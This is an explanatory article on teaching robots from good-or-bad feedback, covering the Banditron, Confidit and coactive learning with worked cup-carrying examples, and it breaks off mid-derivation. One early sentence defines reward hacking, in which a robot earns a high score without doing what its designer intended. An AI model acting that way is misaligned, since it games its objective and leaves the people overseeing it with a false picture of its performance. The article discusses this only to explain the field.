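# Teaching robots with good-or-bad feedback on actions and trajectory segments

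## What a robot is told when someone says good or bad

In learning from binary feedback, a teacher watches a robot act and gives one of two answers, such as right or wrong, good or bad, or first clip or second clip. The teacher is usually a person, but can also be a program that checks the behaviour against a known goal or a trained model that grades video. An algorithm turns the answers either directly into a rule for choosing actions or first into a numerical score that the robot then tries to maximise. The field overlaps with reinforcement learning from human feedback, now best known for its use in training chatbots, but its roots are older. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) cites work on learning from human reward signals from as early as 2001.

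Good-or-bad feedback carries little information. A teacher who says "bad" doesn't explain why, say how bad the behavior was, or offer an alternative, so every algorithm has to assume what the teacher meant. Much of the difference between the algorithms lies in that assumption.

### Why people judge instead of demonstrating or writing rules

The older ways of giving a robot a goal are to write a formula that scores its behaviour, called a reward function, or to show it the task. For placing a bowl on a plate, the formula might combine the distance between the two with a check that the bowl rests on the plate and the gripper is open. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that somebody has to repeat this work for each new task a general-purpose robot takes on. For some tasks, the formula is very hard to write. Christiano, Leike and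 colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of scrambling an egg, where the formula would have to work from the robot's sensor readings. A slightly wrong formula can also lead to reward hacking, in which the robot earns a high score without doing what the designer intended.

Demonstrations avoid the formula but are hard to give. In kinesthetic teaching, a person moves the robot's arm through the task by hand. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), who used two robots with seven-joint arms in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, note that the person must supply both the hand's position at every moment and a configuration of the whole arm that stays consistent over time. Being good at the task does not help much either. Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021), in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*,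 cite a user study that found almost no correlation between how well people assembled parts by hand and how well they did it through the robot.

Some tasks are harder to demonstrate than others. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had eight people record demonstrations by hand guidance, joystick and hand gestures, then replayed the recordings. Between 88 and 99 percent of replays succeeded when the task was to pick up a peg and drop it in a bowl. For wrapping a cable around a fixture, the success rate fell to 58.1 percent with hand guidance, 53.1 percent with the joystick and 48.8 percent with gestures. These rates are low for such a lenient test, in which the robot only had to repeat the recorded motion in the same scene. A cable demonstration took about 24 seconds by hand guidance and more than a minute by the other two methods.

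A person's limited attention also restricts what a robot can learn from them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and the path passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot cannot tell from the recordings alone whether the distance does not matter or the person was too busy to control it.

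People who judge a robot's movements don't have to steer it. In a second paper, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) compared twelve people who chose between pairs of simulated trajectories with twelve others who had guided a real robot arm. On a standard workload questionnaire, those who chose between trajectories reported a physical demand of 3.8, compared with 31.7 for those who guided the arm. Overall workload was 17.4 for the first group and 24.2 for the second, a difference that could easily be chance in groups of this size. Without the physical item, the gap shrank to 20.1 against 22.7. Judging was clearly less physically demanding, but it is less certain that it also took less concentration.

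People can also judge behavior they could never perform. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of human comparisons, although they saw no clear way to write a reward function for one. Demonstrations for current robots also still take a lot of work to collect. Many of these robots run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), large pretrained networks that map camera images and an instruction to robot actions. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık reports that adapting a VLA to a new task usually takes hundreds of high-quality demonstrations.

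Bıyık warns that each judgement gives the robot only a little information, so it may need many more rounds of interaction than it would need demonstrations. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) notes that people also struggle to tell whether a single action in a particular situation was good when the robot has many joints and an unfamiliar body. They find it more natural to compare longer stretches of behaviour.

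### The cup example and the basic terms

Suppose a robot has to carry a full cup across a table. It can carry the cup low and level (L), high and level (H), or tilted (T). The teacher wants L. The robot currently picks L with probability 0.2, H with probability 0.2 and T with probability 0.6. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) includes a similar real case, in which a robot arm carries coffee for a person who wants it closer to the table and teaches this by pushing the arm.

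The state is the robot's situation, such as the positions of its joints and the cup, and an action is what it does next. An action can be as small as a motor command or as large as a choice among ready-made ways to carry the cup, like L, H and T in the example. The policy is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state. In the example, it is just the probabilities of choosing L, H and T. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and a segment is a contiguous part of it.

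A reward function r assigns a number to each state or action, and the robot tries to maximize the sum of these numbers over a run. In the methods discussed here, nobody writes r down. When an algorithm estimates r from feedback, the estimate is called a reward model.

A common simplification is that the reward is linear in a few features, which are measurable aspects of the behaviour such as height or uprightness. The reward of a state s is then r(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the feature values and w holds one weight for each feature. The total reward of a trajectory τ is w · φ(τ), where φ(τ) is the sum of the features along it, so the robot only has to learn the weights. In the cup example, the feature "low" is 1 if the robot keeps the cup near the table, and "level" is 1 if it keeps the cup upright. If T is a low carry with a tilted cup, then φ(L) = (1, 1), φ(H) = (0, 1) and φ(T) = (1,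 0). If the teacher's weights are 1 for low and 2 for level, the three carries score 3, 2 and 1.

Linear scoring also lets us state the attention problem precisely. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues multiply each of the demonstrator's weights by a factor for how closely the demonstrator attended to that feature. The demonstrations depend only on the product. If the product for "low" is near zero, the demonstrator may not care about height, or may care a great deal but have been paying attention to the coffee instead.

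The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the current policy would do on average in the same state. With scores of 3, 2 and 1, the policy's average score is 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.6, so the advantages are +1.4 for L, +0.4 for H and −0.6 for T. In a task with many steps, the calculation also counts the rewards that the action leads to later.

Many of the algorithms learn online, in rounds. In the version of Jain and colleagues, the robot receives a task and proposes the trajectory that scores highest under its current weights. The teacher accepts it or responds with a better one, and the robot adjusts its weights before the next round. Performance is usually measured by regret, which is how far the robot's choices fall short of the best choices, added up or averaged over the rounds. Regret is calculated from the teacher's true scores, which the robot never observes.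 A robot that kept the policy above would have an expected regret of 3 − 1.6 = 1.4 in every round. A learning algorithm with a good guarantee drives average regret towards zero.

### Three choices behind every judgement

The designer first decides whether the teacher judges one behaviour by itself ("that carry was bad") or compares two ("the first carry was better"). An absolute judgement needs only one run, but Kaufmann and colleagues note that it has no built-in reference point, so the teacher must keep a consistent standard unaided. A comparison provides a reference point but requires two behaviours similar enough to compare, which is a problem when runs begin in different conditions.

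Designers also have to decide whether one judgement covers a single action, a segment or a whole run. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) treats this as an adjustable setting, dividing each run into equal segments and giving the learner one binary outcome at the end of each. If a run has 100 steps, five segments mean one judgement for every 20 steps, and one segment means a single judgement for the whole run. Longer segments give the teacher more context but make it harder to work out which action earned the judgement.

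The designer also decides whether to use the feedback to fit a reward model and then train a policy to maximise the predicted reward, or to adjust the policy directly. Kaufmann and colleagues list the benefits of a reward model: standard supervised learning can fit it, engineers can test it separately from the policy, and the robot can keep practising on runs that nobody has labelled. Adjusting the policy directly skips the stage of fitting a reward model.

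These decisions are largely independent, and systems mix them. Christiano and colleagues fit a reward model to comparisons of segments one to two seconds long. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, use absolute labels on whole runs to improve a VLA. They label each run by its outcome and train a network to predict, from any moment in a run, how far the robot still is from success. They use those predictions to compute the advantage of each action, reduce it to one of two values, and give that value to the policy as an extra input during training. On some of their hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the number of jobs completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. It also used demonstrations and expert corrections, so the gains cannot all be attributed to the outcome labels.

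### What one "bad" leaves open

In the cup example, the robot tries T and the teacher says "bad". A yes-or-no answer can divide three candidates into at most two groups, so this one separates T from L and H but does not distinguish L from H. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after a gambler at a row of slot machines who sees only what the chosen machine pays. The current policy produces L in one run out of five on average, so the teacher may wait several runs for a chance to approve of it.

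The judgement does not determine the weights either. Each row below describes a possible teacher, and in every row T is worse than the best carry.

| Weight on low | Weight on level | Score of L | Score of H | Score of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | 20 | 21 | 20 | 1 |

The teacher in the third row wants the cup high, so H is the right answer. In the second row, H is a worse mistake than T. The first and last rows have the three carries in the same order, but T is a small lapse in one and a disaster in the other. A robot needs that distinction if it must sometimes trade a level cup against another aim, such as speed.

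The word "bad" also doesn't identify which action was at fault. The robot may have gripped the cup several seconds earlier at an angle that meant every way of carrying it would tilt the coffee. Working out which actions led to a judgement or an outcome is the problem of credit assignment. The teacher may also have made a mistake, such as pressing the wrong button.

Even a correct judgement depends on the standard the teacher uses. Suppose the robot tries H with the teacher in the first row. H is bad compared with L, the carry this teacher wants, but it is better than what the robot usually does, with an advantage of +0.4, so a teacher who wants to encourage progress will call it good. An algorithm has to either assume one of these standards or estimate which one the teacher is using.

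Researchers interpret the judgement in five main ways. The simplest is as a right-or-wrong label on one action, so "bad" means only that T was not the correct choice. Jain and colleagues instead use feedback that points to a better trajectory, such as H in place of T, though the better one need not be the best. A third way is to treat the judgement as a number to learn from. The number can be a reward that measures the action's own worth, as in the TAMER algorithm, or a verdict on the action relative to the current policy, as in TAMER's successor, COACH. Other methods, including two described in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), treat the judgement as uncertain evidence about what the teacher wants, so "bad" makes T a less likely target but does not rule it out. In the fifth, Christiano and colleagues have the teacher compare two segments, and their algorithm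 fits a reward function under which the preferred segments tend to have higher total reward.

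## The judgement as a right-or-wrong label on one action

The simplest way to use a teacher's "right" or "wrong" is to treat the robot's problem as classification. A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed number of categories, called labels. Here the input is a description of the robot's situation and the labels are its k possible actions, so choosing an action means guessing a label. The teacher has one correct action in mind for each situation. "Right" means the robot guessed that action, and "wrong" means the correct action is one of the other k − 1.

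Much of the mathematics comes from work outside robotics. *Efficient Bandit Algorithms for Online Multiclass Prediction* (Kakade, Shalev-Shwartz and Tewari, 2008) was motivated by web advertising, where a site finds out whether a visitor clicked the advertisement it showed, but not which other advertisement the visitor would have clicked. The paper's algorithm, the Banditron, adapts the much older perceptron, which needs a teacher to name the correct answer.

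### The perceptron and the missing label

For a classifier, the features describe the situation, such as how full the cup is and how far it has to go, rather than a way of carrying the cup, as in the earlier example. The vector x lists these features, and each action has its own weights, w(L), w(H) and w(T). An action's score is the dot product of its weights and x. The robot takes the action with the highest score, called the greedy action.

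Suppose the greedy action is T and the teacher replies that L was correct. The multiclass perceptron then makes two changes:

w(L) ← w(L) + x

w(T) ← w(T) − x

It leaves w(H) alone, and after a correct choice it changes nothing.

The perceptron's guarantee compares it with any fixed set of weights W*, even one chosen with hindsight. Let D be twice the sum of the squared weights in W*. In each round, W* should score the correct action at least one point above every other action. Let S be the hinge loss, the total number of points by which W* falls short of this standard over all rounds. If the length of x never exceeds 1, the perceptron makes at most S + D + √(SD) mistakes. The data are called separable if some W* meets the standard in every round. For that W*, S is zero, so the perceptron makes at most D mistakes however long it runs.

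This result depends on both halves of the update. Adding x to w(L) and subtracting it from w(T) increases the inner product of the robot's weights and W* by W*'s score for L minus its score for T, which is at least one point in the separable case. Subtracting alone doesn't guarantee an increase. W* may well give T a positive score, as long as it gives L a higher one, and the subtraction then reduces the inner product.

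A teacher who says only "wrong" causes trouble here. With two actions nothing is lost, because "wrong" identifies the other action as the right one. With three, the robot can subtract x from T's weights, but the feedback doesn't determine whether to add x to L's or H's. If the robot always takes its greedy action, a "right" gives the perceptron nothing to change, and a "wrong" supports only the subtraction.

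### The Banditron, line by line

The way out is to try other actions now and then. If the robot tries L at random and hears "right", it has learned the full label. The Banditron begins with all weights at zero and has one setting, γ (between 0 and 0.5), which controls how often it explores. In each round it goes through five steps:

1. Find the greedy action.
2. Give every action a probability of γ/k, and give the greedy action an extra 1 − γ.
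3. Draw an action a with these probabilities, perform it, and receive "right" or "wrong".
4. Subtract x from the weights of the greedy action, whatever the answer was.
5. If the answer was "right", add x/P(a) to the weights of a, where P(a) is the probability with which the robot drew it.

(A sentence in the paper gives the probability of exploring as 1 − γ, but the algorithm and the proof both use γ.)

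The division in step 5 is called importance weighting. An action the robot tries one time in ten gets ten times the credit when the teacher approves it, which makes up for the nine times the robot did not try it. With three carries and γ = 0.3, the greedy action has probability 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 and each of the other two has probability 0.1. If L is the correct carry, the possible updates are as follows.

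| Greedy action | Robot tries | Probability | Answer | Change to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | 0.8 | wrong | −x to w(T) |
| T | H | 0.1 | wrong | −x to w(T) |
| T | L | 0.1 | right | +10x to w(L), −x to w(T) |
| L | L | 0.8 | right | +0.25x to w(L) |
| L | H or T | 0.2 | wrong | −x to w(L) |

When T is greedy, w(L) gains 10x with probability 0.1, which averages to x, and w(T) loses x every time. The average update is therefore exactly the perceptron's. When L is greedy, the average change to w(L) is 0.8 × 0.25x − 0.2 × x = 0, and the perceptron would also have changed nothing. The match holds for any choice of probabilities, because the correct action y gains x/P(y) with probability P(y), which averages to x, and step 4 subtracts x from the greedy action's weights.

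A single update can go in the wrong direction. In the last row the robot already favours the correct carry, tries another, is told "wrong", and marks the correct carry down. The updates are sensible only on average, and they vary widely. When T is greedy, the change to w(L) has a mean of x and a standard deviation of 3x. The expected squared size of the whole update is 0.1 × 101 + 0.9 × 1 = 11 times the squared length of x, while the perceptron's is always 2 times. The variation grows if the robot explores less. At γ = 0.03 it would try L one time in a hundred, and each "right" would add 100x to w(L).

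### How many mistakes the Banditron makes

Kakade and colleagues prove that over T rounds the expected number of mistakes is at most

S + γT + 3 max(kD/γ, √(DγT)) + √(kDS/γ).

Here T is the number of rounds, not the tilted carry. The proof follows the perceptron's, and the average update is the same, so the robot's weights align with W* just as fast on average. But individual updates are larger, so the weights can also grow much longer without pointing in the right direction, which produces the terms with k/γ. The term γT accounts for mistakes made while exploring. An intermediate γ works best, because a large one wastes rounds on exploring and a small one makes the updates erratic.

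For separable data, the best γ is √(kD/T), and the bound grows as √(kDT). If the rival's shortfall is instead a fixed fraction of T, as with noisy labels, the best γ shrinks more slowly and the mistakes in excess of S grow as T^(2/3), compared with √T for the perceptron. In both cases, the designer must know roughly how long the robot will train and how large D is to set γ.

In the separable case with three actions, D = 10 and 10,000 rounds, the perceptron makes at most 10 mistakes. The Banditron's bound, with γ at about 0.055, is about 2,190 mistakes, and it keeps rising with the number of rounds.

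A learner with the same one-bit feedback can make far fewer mistakes if computing time is unlimited. Kakade and colleagues describe a halving algorithm that keeps a list of candidate rules and takes the action that the largest number of them recommend. If the feedback is "wrong", it deletes every rule that recommended that action. With k possible actions, each mistake removes at least 1/k of the list, so if one rule on the list is perfect, the learner makes at most k times the natural logarithm of the list's length in mistakes. For three actions and a thousand candidate rules, that is at most 20 mistakes. The algorithm needs no random exploration, but a list fine enough to cover all possible weights grows exponentially with the number of weights.

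They left open whether the number of mistakes on separable data could have a limit that didn't depend on the number of rounds or features. Daniely and Halbertal (2013), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, showed that it could. In the example with D = 10, their bound is about 132 mistakes, however long the robot trains. Their algorithm is also a kind of majority vote over many candidate rules, and they did not address its efficiency. So the gap between 10 and 2,190 comes mostly from wanting a fast algorithm and less from the missing labels.

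In experiments, the Banditron learned more slowly than the perceptron. On a million artificial documents with nine separable topics, the perceptron's error rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/T and the Banditron's to 1/T^0.55, close to what the theory predicts. When the researchers corrupted 5 percent of the labels, the final error rates were 10 percent for the perceptron and 13 percent for the Banditron. On about 674,000 Reuters news stories with four topics, the final error rates were 5.3 percent for the perceptron and 16.3 percent for the Banditron. The Banditron ran there with γ = 0.05 and departed from its greedy choice in fewer than 4 percent of rounds, so most of the 11-point gap must come from poorer weights. These results are for the best γ in the wide range the researchers tried, an advantage that a person training one robot would not have.

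### Confidence bounds in place of random trials

The Banditron explores as often in familiar situations as in strange ones, and as often in the last round as in the first. When it explores, it is as likely to try an action with a very low score as a close runner-up. Crammer and Gentile (2011), in *Multiclass Classification with Bandit Feedback using Adaptive Regularization*, make these criticisms and propose Confidit, which explores where it is uncertain.

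Confidit builds on the second-order perceptron. For each action it keeps the weights and a matrix A, which records the feature vectors of the situations in which the robot has tried that action. From A it computes an uncertainty, ε = √(η · xᵀA⁻¹x), which is large when the current feature vector x is unlike those recorded. The number η sets how much uncertainty counts. The robot adds each action's uncertainty to its score and takes the action with the highest sum, which is called an upper confidence bound. The robot may therefore choose an action because its score is high or because it has hardly tried that action in similar situations.

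The guarantee depends on a model of how the teacher's labels arise. Each action i has a hidden weight vector u(i), and the probability that i is the correct action in situation x is (α + u(i) · x)/(α + 1). The designer has to know α, which lies between −1 and 1. With α = 1 the formula becomes (1 + u(i) · x)/2, so the action is certainly correct when u(i) · x is 1, certainly wrong when it is −1, and correct half the time when it is 0.

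Under this model, Confidit can learn from a "wrong" without knowing the correct action. With α = 1, it adds x to the tried action's record after a "right" and subtracts x after a "wrong". If T is correct in 20 percent of such situations, the signs of these updates, counted as +1 and −1, average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which is T's hidden score. For other values of α, the algorithm sometimes reverses the sign at random after a "wrong" to keep the average correct. Confidit thus estimates how often each action is right, rather than trying to reconstruct the missing label as the Banditron does.

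It behaves differently in the cup example. Suppose the situation never changes, so x is always 1, and let α = 1 and η = 1. Every action starts with a score of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.5. The robot tries T, and the teacher labels it wrong. T's score drops to −0.2 and its uncertainty to 0.447, for a total of 0.247. The robot then tries H, which gets the same label and the same total. It tries L next, the teacher labels it right, and L's total rises to 0.647. From then on, the robot carries the cup low and level. If the teacher had rejected L by mistake, all three totals would have been 0.247, and the robot would have started trying the three actions again.

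Crammer and Gentile prove that regret, measured against a predictor that knows the hidden vectors, grows at most in proportion to √T · log T. If the best action always leads the others by a fixed margin, regret grows only as the square of log T. Both rates are slower than the Banditron's T^(2/3), but Confidit's guarantee requires labels drawn from the linear model and a known α of at least 0, while the Banditron's holds for any sequence of labels. Confidit's worst-case bound also grows with the number of weights. For text data with hundreds of thousands of word features, it exceeds the number of rounds and so gives no useful limit on regret.

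The version they tested also differs from the one in the theorem, so the regret bound does not cover it. They replaced the theoretical multiplier of the uncertainty with a constant η, tuned by cross-validation, because the theoretical value overestimates the real uncertainty. They also dropped a step that projects the weights back into the range the model allows, reduced the matrices to their diagonals for speed, and set α to 1.

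Those experiments used nine text-classification datasets with 3 to 34 labels each. The table gives test error rates in percent for four of them, first with clean training labels and then after the researchers replaced 30 percent of the training labels with random ones. The perceptron and AROW, a more advanced algorithm, learned from the full labels, while the Banditron and Confidit learned only from whether each of their predictions was right or wrong.

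| Dataset (labels) | Noise | Perceptron | AROW | Banditron | Confidit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (20) | none | 20.04 | 8.14 | 50.52 | 12.41 |
| | 30% | 45.88 | 21.41 | 65.71 | 30.45 |
| Amazon reviews (3) | none | 5.52 | 4.47 | 7.54 | 6.67 |
| | 30% | 28.70 | 6.22 | 31.70 | 17.16 |
| Enron B emails (10) | none | 34.02 | 27.11 | 42.49 | 37.89 |
| | 30% | 55.52 | 37.17 | 61.10 | 50.57 |
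| Reuters (4) | none | 4.29 | 2.92 | 4.59 | 3.55 |
| | 30% | 35.34 | 4.53 | 36.61 | 11.70 |

Confidit beat the Banditron on all nine datasets. It also beat both the perceptron and the second-order perceptron, which saw the full labels, on three datasets with clean labels, on five at 10 percent noise (one of them by less than a tenth of a point), and on all nine at 30 percent noise. A good algorithm with one-bit feedback can therefore beat a weaker algorithm with full labels. These results do not show that one bit is as good as a full label, because AROW, which also saw the full labels, had the lowest error on every dataset at all three noise levels.

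The noise in these tests also harms a one-bit learner less than the 30 percent rate suggests. With 20 labels and 30 percent of them replaced at random, a correct guess gets "wrong" 28.5 percent of the time, but an incorrect guess gets "right" only 1.5 percent of the time. A person who presses the wrong button makes both errors, and gives false praise far more often than 1.5 percent of the time. The online runs also went through the training data ten times, so a learner could try several labels on the same document, whereas a robot rarely meets exactly the same situation twice.

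Confidit explored less than the Banditron on seven of the nine datasets, and less and less as training went on. It explored more on the two Amazon datasets, which had the most features. Crammer and Gentile suggest that rare words kept appearing there, and that each one raised the algorithm's uncertainty again. A robot whose surroundings are described by many features could face the same problem. In the journal version, Crammer and Gentile (2013) add four vowel-recognition tasks and report broadly similar findings.

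### Robots that learned from right and wrong

Nagi, Ngo and colleagues (2012), at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Lugano, applied these methods to robots. In *Incremental Learning using Partial Feedback for Gesture-based Human-Swarm Interaction*, a swarm of robots learned to recognise hand gestures from a person who answered yes or no to the swarm's guesses. They report good accuracy on real gesture images with fairly few examples and small swarms.

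Ngo, Luciw and colleagues then developed an algorithm in the same family as Confidit, intended for human-robot interaction (*Upper Confidence Weighted Learning for Efficient Exploration in Multiclass Prediction*, 2013). Like Confidit, it adds an uncertainty to each score, but it takes its underlying classifier from a method designed for noisy data. On one human-robot interaction dataset and two standard benchmarks, it outperformed other one-bit learners and sometimes outperformed learners that saw the full labels. The longer journal article, *Efficient Interactive Multiclass Learning from Binary Feedback* (2014), adds that a human teacher will sometimes give the wrong answer. The group also presented the approach in *Human-Robot Cooperation* (Nagi, Ngo and colleagues, 2014), a one-page contribution to that year's conference on human-robot interaction.

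In this work the robot's "action" was to name what it saw. Its guess did not move anything, and the person could show the next gesture whatever it guessed. So the experiments support one-bit feedback for teaching a robot to recognise things, but they provide little evidence about teaching it to move.

The group also moved beyond one-bit feedback in a later system. In *Wisdom of the swarm for cooperative decision-making in human-swarm interaction* (Nagi, Ngo and colleagues, 2015), the person does nothing when the swarm is right and sends the number of the correct gesture when it is wrong. This restores the full label, so the swarm can use the ordinary perceptron again. When the list of gestures is short, sending the number takes the person little extra effort.

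### What the missing label costs

Suppose the robot meets an unfamiliar situation in which one of k actions is correct, and it doesn't know which. If the teacher names the correct action, the robot makes at most one mistake. If the teacher says only "right" or "wrong", the robot has to try the actions one by one and makes (k − 1)/2 mistakes on average. For the three carries, the average is one mistake. An arm with seven joints, each of which can turn either way or stay still, has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions at each step, so the average is 1,093 mistakes.

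This simple case is close to the worst possible. In *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification*, Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2024) proved that when some candidate rule is perfect and the learner can choose at random, one-bit feedback multiplies the best achievable number of mistakes by at most a constant times k, and that the increase is that large for some sets of rules. For learners that cannot choose at random, the worst-case factor is k log k.

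Regret can be much smaller when the robot has few rules to choose between. *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification* (Erez, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that one rule is perfect and measures regret against the best rule in a list of N. With k actions and T rounds, the best possible regret is the smaller of N + √T and √(kT), apart from logarithmic factors. For 50 candidate rules, 100 actions and 10,000 rounds, that is about 150 instead of 1,000. N + √T doesn't depend on the number of actions, and over a long run its dominant term, √T, is the same as with full labels. With a long list of rules, this advantage disappears and regret of √(kT) is unavoidable.

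Recent work studies how many examples a learner needs before it can be trusted, without counting the mistakes it makes while learning. The obvious method is to guess at random. With k possible labels, a guess is correct about once in k tries, so this takes about k times as many examples as learning from the correct labels. *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback* (Hanneke, Meng and colleagues, 2026) improves on this with a procedure called ListCascade. The learner first guesses among all k labels and uses its correct guesses to learn a rule that shortlists about half the labels for each situation. It then guesses only within the shortlist, learns to halve it again, and continues until one label is left.

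They also prove that, up to logarithmic factors, no method can do better. The number of examples needed depends on the number of plausible alternatives to the correct action, summed over all kinds of situation. Suppose there are ten independent kinds of situation and 100 actions. If nine of the ten have one plausible alternative and the tenth has 99, the total is 9 + 99 = 108. The older analysis would have used 10 × 100 = 1,000. This is encouraging for robots, because most of a robot's possible movements are useless in most situations. But the theory gives this benefit only if the set of candidate rules already reflects that fact, so somebody has to build that knowledge in.

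Requiring greater confidence in the result can also multiply the number of examples needed, up to a point, instead of adding to it. *Bandit Multiclass PAC Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2026) constructs families of rules for which this happens.

These figures count rounds, not the teacher's time. Hanneke and colleagues point out that answering "Is this a horse?" is much quicker than finding the right category in a long list. One-bit feedback makes most sense when naming the correct answer is slow or impossible. This tends to happen when k is large, which is also when one-bit feedback needs the most rounds.

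### When an action changes what comes next

In these models, a guess does not determine the next input. For example, showing an advertisement that nobody clicks does not determine who visits next. A robot's actions, however, affect what it faces next, as in the earlier example of the badly gripped cup. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Machine Learning for Multiple Modalities* (Cuayáhuitl, Frommberger and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the difference between supervised learning, in which each input has its own correct label, and reinforcement learning, which evaluates actions by their long-run effect on a goal.

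The guarantees permit such effects but don't measure them. In Crammer and Gentile's analysis, each new situation may depend on what happened before, but regret compares the robot's choice with the ideal predictor's choice in the same situation. Erez and colleagues define regret the same way. The comparison therefore leaves out the better situations that the ideal predictor's own earlier choices would have led to.

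Suppose a run has ten steps. The robot grips the cup badly in the first step, and after that every available movement spills some coffee, so the teacher rejects all ten actions. A good rival controlling the run from the start would have gripped the cup properly and made no mistakes. But regret compares the two in the situations the robot met, and in the last nine of those the rival would have been wrong too. The robot's regret is therefore only one mistake, even though its bad grip led to the other nine.

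When one candidate rule is perfect, the guarantees are stronger than this example suggests. Daniely and Halbertal's bound then limits the total number of wrong actions on any sequence of situations, including one that the robot's own actions produced. Even so, Filmus and colleagues show that with one-bit feedback, an opponent who chooses each situation based on the learner's earlier guesses can, for some problems, force about k times as many mistakes as one who fixes the sequence in advance. With full labels, both opponents can force the same number. A count of mistakes also ignores their consequences, so carrying a cup slightly too high counts the same as dropping it on the floor.

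Exploration also has worse consequences for a robot. With three actions and γ as low as 0.01, the Banditron picks a non-greedy action in only 0.7 percent of steps, but the chance that it does so at least once in a run of 100 steps is almost even. If one of those actions tips the cup, about half the runs could fail because of the learning method. Confidit also has to tilt a cup to find out that tilting is wrong, although it does not act at random.

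The teacher can solve part of the problem by calling an action "right" only if it is the best move given everything that follows. The robot then has a proper label for each situation and does not need to plan. But the teacher now has to do the planning, and may already struggle to judge single movements. The assumption that only one action is correct also fits robots badly. If L and H are both acceptable and L is already the greedy action, the Banditron still adds x to w(H) each round on average, although the robot has nothing to correct. Kakade and colleagues recognised this problem in advertising, where a click on one advertisement does not make the others wrong.

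A designer can avoid much of this by making each action a complete piece of work, like L, H and T. If every run starts with a fresh cup, one choice does not affect the next. *Errors in human robot interactions and their effects on robot learning* (2020) sketches a similar use, in which a robot responds to a person's gesture by putting an object in one of several reachable places, and the person says whether it chose correctly. Somebody has to list the options in advance, though. A robot arm can follow infinitely many paths across a table, and if the list is long, nearly every answer will be "wrong".

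## The judgement as a pointer to a better trajectory

A teacher who cannot identify the best of infinitely many paths across a table may still be able to find a better one than the robot's. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) built coactive learning on this ability in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, and Jain and colleagues later adopted its loop of proposals and corrections. Shivaswamy and Joachims were thinking mainly of websites. If a site recommends film A and the customer browses and then rents film B, its operators can infer that the customer prefers B to A, though the customer may have missed an even better film.

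A correction of this kind carries more information than "wrong" but less than the correct answer.

### How much better the alternative must be

If every correction were only a hair better than the robot's proposal, the robot might never get anywhere. Shivaswamy and Joachims therefore compare the size of the improvement with the room for improvement. Let U(y) be the teacher's true score for trajectory y. In round t the robot proposes y_t, the teacher returns ȳ_t, and the best trajectory for that task is y*_t. Feedback is strictly α-informative if

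U(ȳ_t) − U(y_t) ≥ α (U(y*_t) − U(y_t))

for some α above 0 and at most 1. Each correction then closes at least a fraction α of the gap between the robot's proposal and the best trajectory. With α = 1 the teacher must return the best trajectory every time, and with α = 0.1 closing a tenth of the gap is enough.

People sometimes make things worse, so the general definition of α-informative feedback subtracts a slack term ξ_t from the right-hand side:

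U(ȳ_t) − U(y_t) ≥ α (U(y*_t) − U(y_t)) − ξ_t

The slack is how far the teacher fell short in that round. Any feedback fits the definition with enough slack, but the guarantee weakens as the slack adds up. A looser version, expected α-informative feedback, requires the inequality to hold only on average over the answers the teacher might give. The robot doesn't need to know α or the slack, which appear only in the analysis.

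To check whether ordinary behaviour points to improvements, Shivaswamy and Joachims reanalysed a study in which 16 students answered ten questions using Google. They moved every result a student had clicked to the top of the original list and compared the two lists using five assessors' judgements. The new list was better for about 60 percent of queries and worse for about 10 percent. In most other cases the lists were identical, because the student had clicked only the top result or nothing. The pattern also held for students who saw their results in reverse order.

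### The preference perceptron on the cup

In the preference perceptron, the algorithm for this kind of feedback, the robot's weights start at zero. In each round it proposes the trajectory with the highest score w · φ(y), and after the correction it makes one change:

w ← w + φ(ȳ) − φ(y)

Features that the teacher increased gain weight, and features that the teacher reduced lose it.

In the cup example, let T now be a high carry with a tilted cup, so it has neither feature. With "level" listed first and "low" second, φ(L) = (1, 1), φ(H) = (1, 0) and φ(T) = (0, 0). If the teacher's true weights are (1, 1), L is worth 2, H is worth 1 and T is worth 0.

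| Round | Robot's weights | Robot proposes | Teacher returns | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | T, in a three-way tie | H | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | H, tied with L | L | (1, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | L | L | (1, 1) |

The correction in round 1 gains one of the two available points, so α is 0.5. The correction in round 2 gains the remaining point. The robot carries the cup correctly from round 3 onwards, so its total regret is 2 + 1 = 3.

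The Banditron keeps separate weights for each action, but here all trajectories share one set, so correcting one carry changes the scores of others. After round 1, L's score has risen from 0 to 1, although the teacher has not yet shown L to the robot.

Like a bare "bad", these two corrections do not determine the teacher's weights. A teacher with weights of 2 for level and 1 for low would have given the same corrections. The difference in weights would matter if L were blocked and the robot had to choose between H and a low carry with a tilted cup. The robot scores those two options equally, but this teacher does not.

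### Why the average regret shrinks

Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that the average regret over T rounds is at most

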